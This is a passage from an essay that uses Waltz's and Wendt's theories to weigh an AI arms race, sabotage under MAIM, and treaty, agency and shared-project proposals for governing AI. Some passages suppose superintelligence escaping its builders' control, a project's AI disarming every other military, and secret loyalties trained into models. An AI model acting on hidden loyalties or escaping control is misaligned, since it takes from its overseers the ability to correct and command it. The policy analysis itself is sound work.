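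Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects others to. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an invented example of a trust dilemma, a state gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect an average of 4*p* points from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. Swapping the top two scores, so that racing alone earns 4 and mutual restraint 3, turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then averages 2 + 2*p* and holding back 3*p*, so racing is better at every value of *p*.

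Much therefore depends on whether leaders would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think they should, given the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home, but officials may rank the outcomes differently. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that in a race some would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control, much as some in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

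Fearon's argument casts doubt on the assumption that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. If secure nuclear arsenals would survive superintelligence, the advantage is not decisive, the United States has less need to race, and China has less reason to bomb data centres. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could start a war because it wrongly believed a rival's AI was about to defeat its deterrent. For this reason, Kreps regards the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger and argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because he expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety.

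### How much of this is Waltz's balancing

Both arguments share Waltz's starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a system without a central authority, in which states strengthen themselves for security. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first. In both accounts, as in Waltz's, a rival's power is alarming even if its intentions are good, because nobody can guarantee that those intentions will last.

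Hendrycks and colleagues differ from Waltz over how well informed and rational states have to be. In Waltz's theory, irrational states learn from competition or suffer for it, which takes time and allows for many mistakes. Under MAIM, a state that misjudges its rival's project, or notices it a year late, may never get a chance to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors.

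Sabotage also differs from balancing in its means. In Waltz's theory, states balance by building up their own strength or finding allies, whereas sabotage holds the leader back. It has the same purpose and may be the only option for a state that has fallen too far behind to catch up, but Waltz's evidence that balances tend to form is not evidence that sabotage works. He also expected balances to form eventually but could not say when, and with superintelligence that might be too late. If a single leader could disarm every other state in its first year of superiority, balancing would have to succeed every time to preserve anarchy, and Waltz never claimed that it would.

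### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not disarm the Soviet Union or make it obey during those four years. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Waltz thought the world was already bipolar, so on his account the nuclear monopoly did not even make it unipolar.

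It also did not lead to preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear power, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States let both programmes go ahead, though these were two of the best opportunities for an attack. This counts against the idea that great powers will reliably sabotage a rival's decisive project. The best-known successful attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Stuxnet and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, were against much weaker countries.

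The American atomic monopoly may understate how useful a lead in AI would be. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in the middle of 1947, and its bombers would have struggled to reach many Soviet targets. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops stood within reach of Western Europe. Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system might help to design its successor. Advanced AI could also strengthen the economy, the armed forces and the intelligence services at the same time. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, helped by spies who obtained enough of the American design to save its scientists a good deal of time. If AI progressed at ten times its old rate, a four-year lead would amount to forty years of progress at the old rate.

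In another respect, the comparison makes world rule look easier than it would be now. The United States did not try to disarm the Soviet Union in 1945, even though Stalin could not destroy an American city, whereas China and Russia can already destroy many.

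## World government by agreement: treaties, agencies and a shared AI project

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly by agreement. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union insisted that the bombs be destroyed first and expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority, and the plan was never adopted.

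Several groups now propose something similar for AI. Waltz's 1979 book explains why he expected such plans to fail.

### Waltz's argument against a world authority

Waltz compared states to the customers of a bank. If they all leave their money in, the bank survives, but anyone who expects the others to withdraw theirs does best to withdraw first. If the others do run, a customer who stays for the common good loses the money without saving the bank. Governments eventually stopped most bank runs by insuring deposits, but the world has no government that could do the same for states.

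Waltz was therefore dismissive of appeals to the common interest. In the 1950s some writers concluded that the world must disarm or face destruction, and in the 1970s others gave similar warnings about population, poverty and pollution. Waltz replied that "necessities do not create possibilities". He argued that only the major states are strong enough for such tasks, and each has to look after itself first.

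Setting up an agency does not avoid the problem. Waltz argued that an international agency that can act effectively either acquires some of the powers of a state or needs the consent of the main states concerned. His example of an agency with state powers was the papacy under Innocent III, who ruled territory in central Italy and made King John of England his vassal in 1213. The United Nations force in Sinai needed Egypt's consent. It had stood between Egypt and Israel for ten years when Egypt told it to leave in May 1967. The UN agreed to withdraw it, and the two countries were at war within three weeks.

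If states gave an agency real power, they still could not safely disarm unless it could protect each of them from the others, so the stronger the members were, the stronger it would have to be. But the stronger the agency, the more each member would want to control it and fear a rival's control of it. Waltz thought the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Something similar happened in the United States after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860. Seven slave states left the Union before he took office because they feared what a federal government under him would do about slavery.

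The bank-run argument shows why urging states to cooperate fails, but it does not rule out bargains in which each state can check on the others. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, countries phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Waltz could answer that substitutes were affordable and that nobody's survival depended on those chemicals. An agreement on AI looks harder to reach. *Global, selective, or both?*, a study of cooperation on AI governance, finds that many countries are wary of rules that might constrain them because they perceive an AI race, and that there is no consensus on how serious the danger is.

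The historical record also supports Waltz. CWPS (2025), in a blog post on technological risk and world government, concedes that more than a century of organised campaigning has not moved the world towards a free federal government. Weak international organisations have emerged as stopgaps, and they have become weaker in recent decades.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt started from a similar point but reached the opposite conclusion, that anarchy itself will produce a world state. He guessed that this would happen within a hundred years. Wendt is a constructivist, a scholar who traces much of what states want to shared ideas about who they are. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) cites his argument as a sign that the subject was returning to mainstream scholarship.

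Wendt's argument is teleological, meaning that it explains a process partly by the end towards which it develops. He compares the process to the growth of a kitten, which does not seek to become a cat but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. Waltz had rejected this kind of reasoning about world government in 1979, writing that wishing final causes were efficient ones does not make them so.

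Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. To form one, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about force from an authority above them. They could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, and no single person would have to be in charge. Wendt thought the European Union was already not far from meeting these requirements within its region.

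Military technology is one force pushing states toward world government, a point Wendt takes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. States that fear one another compete to build better weapons, so war becomes more destructive and small political units become less able to protect their people. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories, and nuclear missiles may be making today's states obsolete in the same way. But Wendt admits that technology is not enough. Nuclear deterrence works well enough that states may prefer a stand-off to a common ruler. Even if all of them would gain from submitting to one, none wants to go first.

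He therefore adds a second force, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as having rights, and they will sometimes die for it. A political order that denies them recognition has to rely on coercion, which takes a lot of resources and seldom lasts.

These forces move the world through five stages. In the first, states recognise no rights in one another, and conquest is always possible. In the second, rivals who have exhausted themselves without conquering each other accept each other's sovereignty. They still fight limited wars, but as weapons improve, citizens grow less willing to die in them. In the third, states settle all their disputes peacefully, but they have no protection if a revolution somewhere brings an aggressor to power. In the fourth, they therefore promise to defend one another.

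Wendt agrees with Waltz that even this fourth stage is anarchy, because any state may leave and rearm. He calls the step from there to a world state the most difficult in his argument. Small states have obvious reasons to want binding protection, but a great power can already protect itself. Wendt argues that weaker groups will keep demanding recognition and that destructive weapons will spread to them. In 2003 he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. In his view, great powers would eventually find it safer to accept a common law than to face more and more of these threats.

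That answer is not convincing so far. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and no great power gave up any sovereignty as a result. Great powers can also respond to small threats by attacking or isolating them. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable". Constructivists usually hold that people make the social world and can make it differently, so a world state is possible but not certain. Wendt had already answered that people still choose how a world state forms and how quickly, but not whether it does.

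Wendt's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today. But he acknowledges in a note that much of this consolidation came by conquest, so it is weak evidence that states will unite by agreement. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt counts that as progress, because peoples have to win recognition before they can willingly join a larger whole. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it.

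Other critics worry more about what a world state would be like than about whether one will come. *Introduction to world state futures* contrasts Danilo Zolo, who asks whether a world state would degenerate into universal despotism, with David Held, who explores whether it could be democratic. Wendt replies that a despotic world state would not last, since the people it refused to recognise would resist. But AI surveillance might make such resistance impossible.

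AI may strengthen another part of his argument. Deterrence can prevent a deliberate attack, but it does not protect against a government accidentally losing control of a superintelligence it has built. If that danger is real, a stand-off between AI powers is less tolerable than a nuclear one, and states have more reason to want a common authority, though they would still face Waltz's problem of who submits first.

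### Four proposals for AI

The current proposals range from a statement of principles to an organisation that would own the only advanced AI, and they can be sorted using Waltz's questions about hierarchy.

| Proposal | Who commands | Who enforces | Can a state leave? | Grade of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, at any time | Unit-level |
| Treaty with inspections | A council led by the United States and China | The member states | Those two can, but others might face sanctions or sabotage | Unit-level |
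| Agency that can shut down data centres | The agency, on AI only | Host governments, or forces of its own | Yes, unless the agency has the strength to stop it | Unit-level in the first case, possibly transformation in the second |
| Single project with the only advanced AI | A board on which the United States has most votes | The members, and later perhaps the project's AI | Probably at first, perhaps not later | Unit-level at first, then possibly a change of polarity or a transformation |

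Britain has made the mildest of these proposals. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good ends and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

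The announcement names no body to enforce any of this, and the G20 has no power to bind its members. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek the agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Waltz likewise thought that any agency without the powers of a state needs the support of the major powers. The compact could still help governments learn of dangers sooner if laboratories everywhere reported accidents in the same form, which Waltz would class as an improvement in process.

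Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something far stricter, a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetical operations (FLOP), and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

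The treaty also bans some research, because better algorithms would defeat the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold would match what a run at the upper threshold, a hundred times larger, achieves today. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and protect whistleblowers as well as count chips. Scher and colleagues thought this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number is less reassuring now that AI agents do a growing share of the research. Scher and colleagues had wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of this work, since governments would otherwise have to police the use of finished models too.

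An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Inspections are meant to catch secret violations, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections cannot prevent open ones. Members would respond to open violations with diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally whatever means they had of disrupting the offender's project. These measures might work against a small country, but using them against the United States or China would amount to one great power threatening another, which already happens under anarchy. Smaller states might feel that the two powers ruled them, but the two powers would still have no authority above them. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

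Would an agency with the power to shut down AI systems be different? The Millennium Project (2024), a group that studies the future, asked how effective it would be to create a UN agency for AGI, and to put the most powerful chips in a few computing centres under international supervision, with equal access rights for all parties. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* points out that nuclear energy and civil aviation have international frameworks, while AGI has none.

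Such an agency might be given the power to shut down any data centre in the world. If it could only send orders to governments, it would depend on their obedience. Even if it could switch off the hardware remotely, a government could send soldiers to the site and have engineers bypass the switch. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To stop a great power from defying it in a similar way, the agency would need forces able to defeat that power, which would make it something like a state.

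An authority over data centres alone might amount to world government if armies could no longer fight without AI. Waltz's main question is who may decide on force, and although states would keep their armies, the authority could disarm them by shutting off the data centres. The same legal power might therefore begin as modest technical regulation and, without any amendment to the treaty, transform the international structure by the next decade.

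### A single shared project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the most ambitious of the four. A group of democracies would build AGI together and ban other large training runs in their territory unless the project approved them. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Countries that stayed out but trained no large models would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

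*Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* treats Intelsat, the organisation that built a global system of communications satellites from 1964, as proof that countries can share a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The United States began with 61 per cent of the shares and later accepted less. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It could do so safely because a country that controlled Intelsat could earn money from telephone calls but could not use the satellites to conquer other countries.

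Forethought proposes safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the AI project. Half the computing power would be on American soil, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought therefore assumes that the members would struggle for control, as Waltz predicted.

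The voting rules show how hard it is to settle that struggle in a written agreement. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders get 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing get 10 per cent, and later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two thirds of the votes. But companies can buy shares without gaining votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of the votes, just enough to make major decisions alone too. The proposal also requires six of the nine founders to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty attached to it omits this requirement.

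The draft also has no rule about members leaving. At first a member could presumably leave, though it would lose its access to frontier chips and its say in how the project was run, but later it might not dare to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly enough to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become a world government without anyone having planned that. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed, and the AI might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

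This would be world government by agreement for the project's members, though they might have joined thinking it was only a research project. Everyone else would have been conquered by a coalition. Before then, the project might give the United States such a lead that China was no longer a great power, which would change the polarity of the system. A slower project that shared its results widely would change neither the ordering principle nor the number of great powers.

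### Whether AI makes a world authority easier to build

Waltz thought an emerging world authority could not mobilise the resources needed to regulate its members. AI could greatly reduce the resources required. Programs could search satellite images and electricity records for hidden data centres. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's code, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be erased, so that rivals learned no trade secrets. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant chips will eventually reduce the need for inspectors to visit sites. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, which gives inspectors something physical to look for.

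Cheap inspection weakens the bank-run argument, since a state that can see its rivals holding back has less reason to race. But the state would still have to decide what to do if it caught a rival cheating. States would also have to trust the inspecting program. China would not accept an American program's findings unless its own experts could be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

AI would remove one of Waltz's obstacles to world government by making rules easier to enforce, but it would also make the struggle he predicted over control of that government more dangerous. An authority that relied on soldiers would have to recruit them from its members, who could call them home. With an army of machines, it could enforce its rules even on great powers, which would then have much more reason to fight over who ran it.

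The stakes would also last longer. Parties that lose an election usually accept the result because they may win the next one, but whoever controlled the first superintelligence might never have to give it up. Forethought suggests an interim arrangement, which its draft treaty would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. This would formally keep the question open, but the members who controlled the AI by then would negotiate from overwhelming strength.

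The draft treaty's more original answer is to build the AI so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. If that worked, a government that captured the board would gain much less. Waltz did not consider an agency whose officials could be designed to refuse illegal orders. But the members would then compete over who wrote the AI's rules. Each would also have to be certain that nobody had trained a secret loyalty into it, and current methods cannot provide that certainty.

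Countries outside the project would have the same reasons to sabotage it that rival states in a race have to sabotage each other. Forethought recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, but China would have to decide, while it could still stop the project, whether to rely on those promises.
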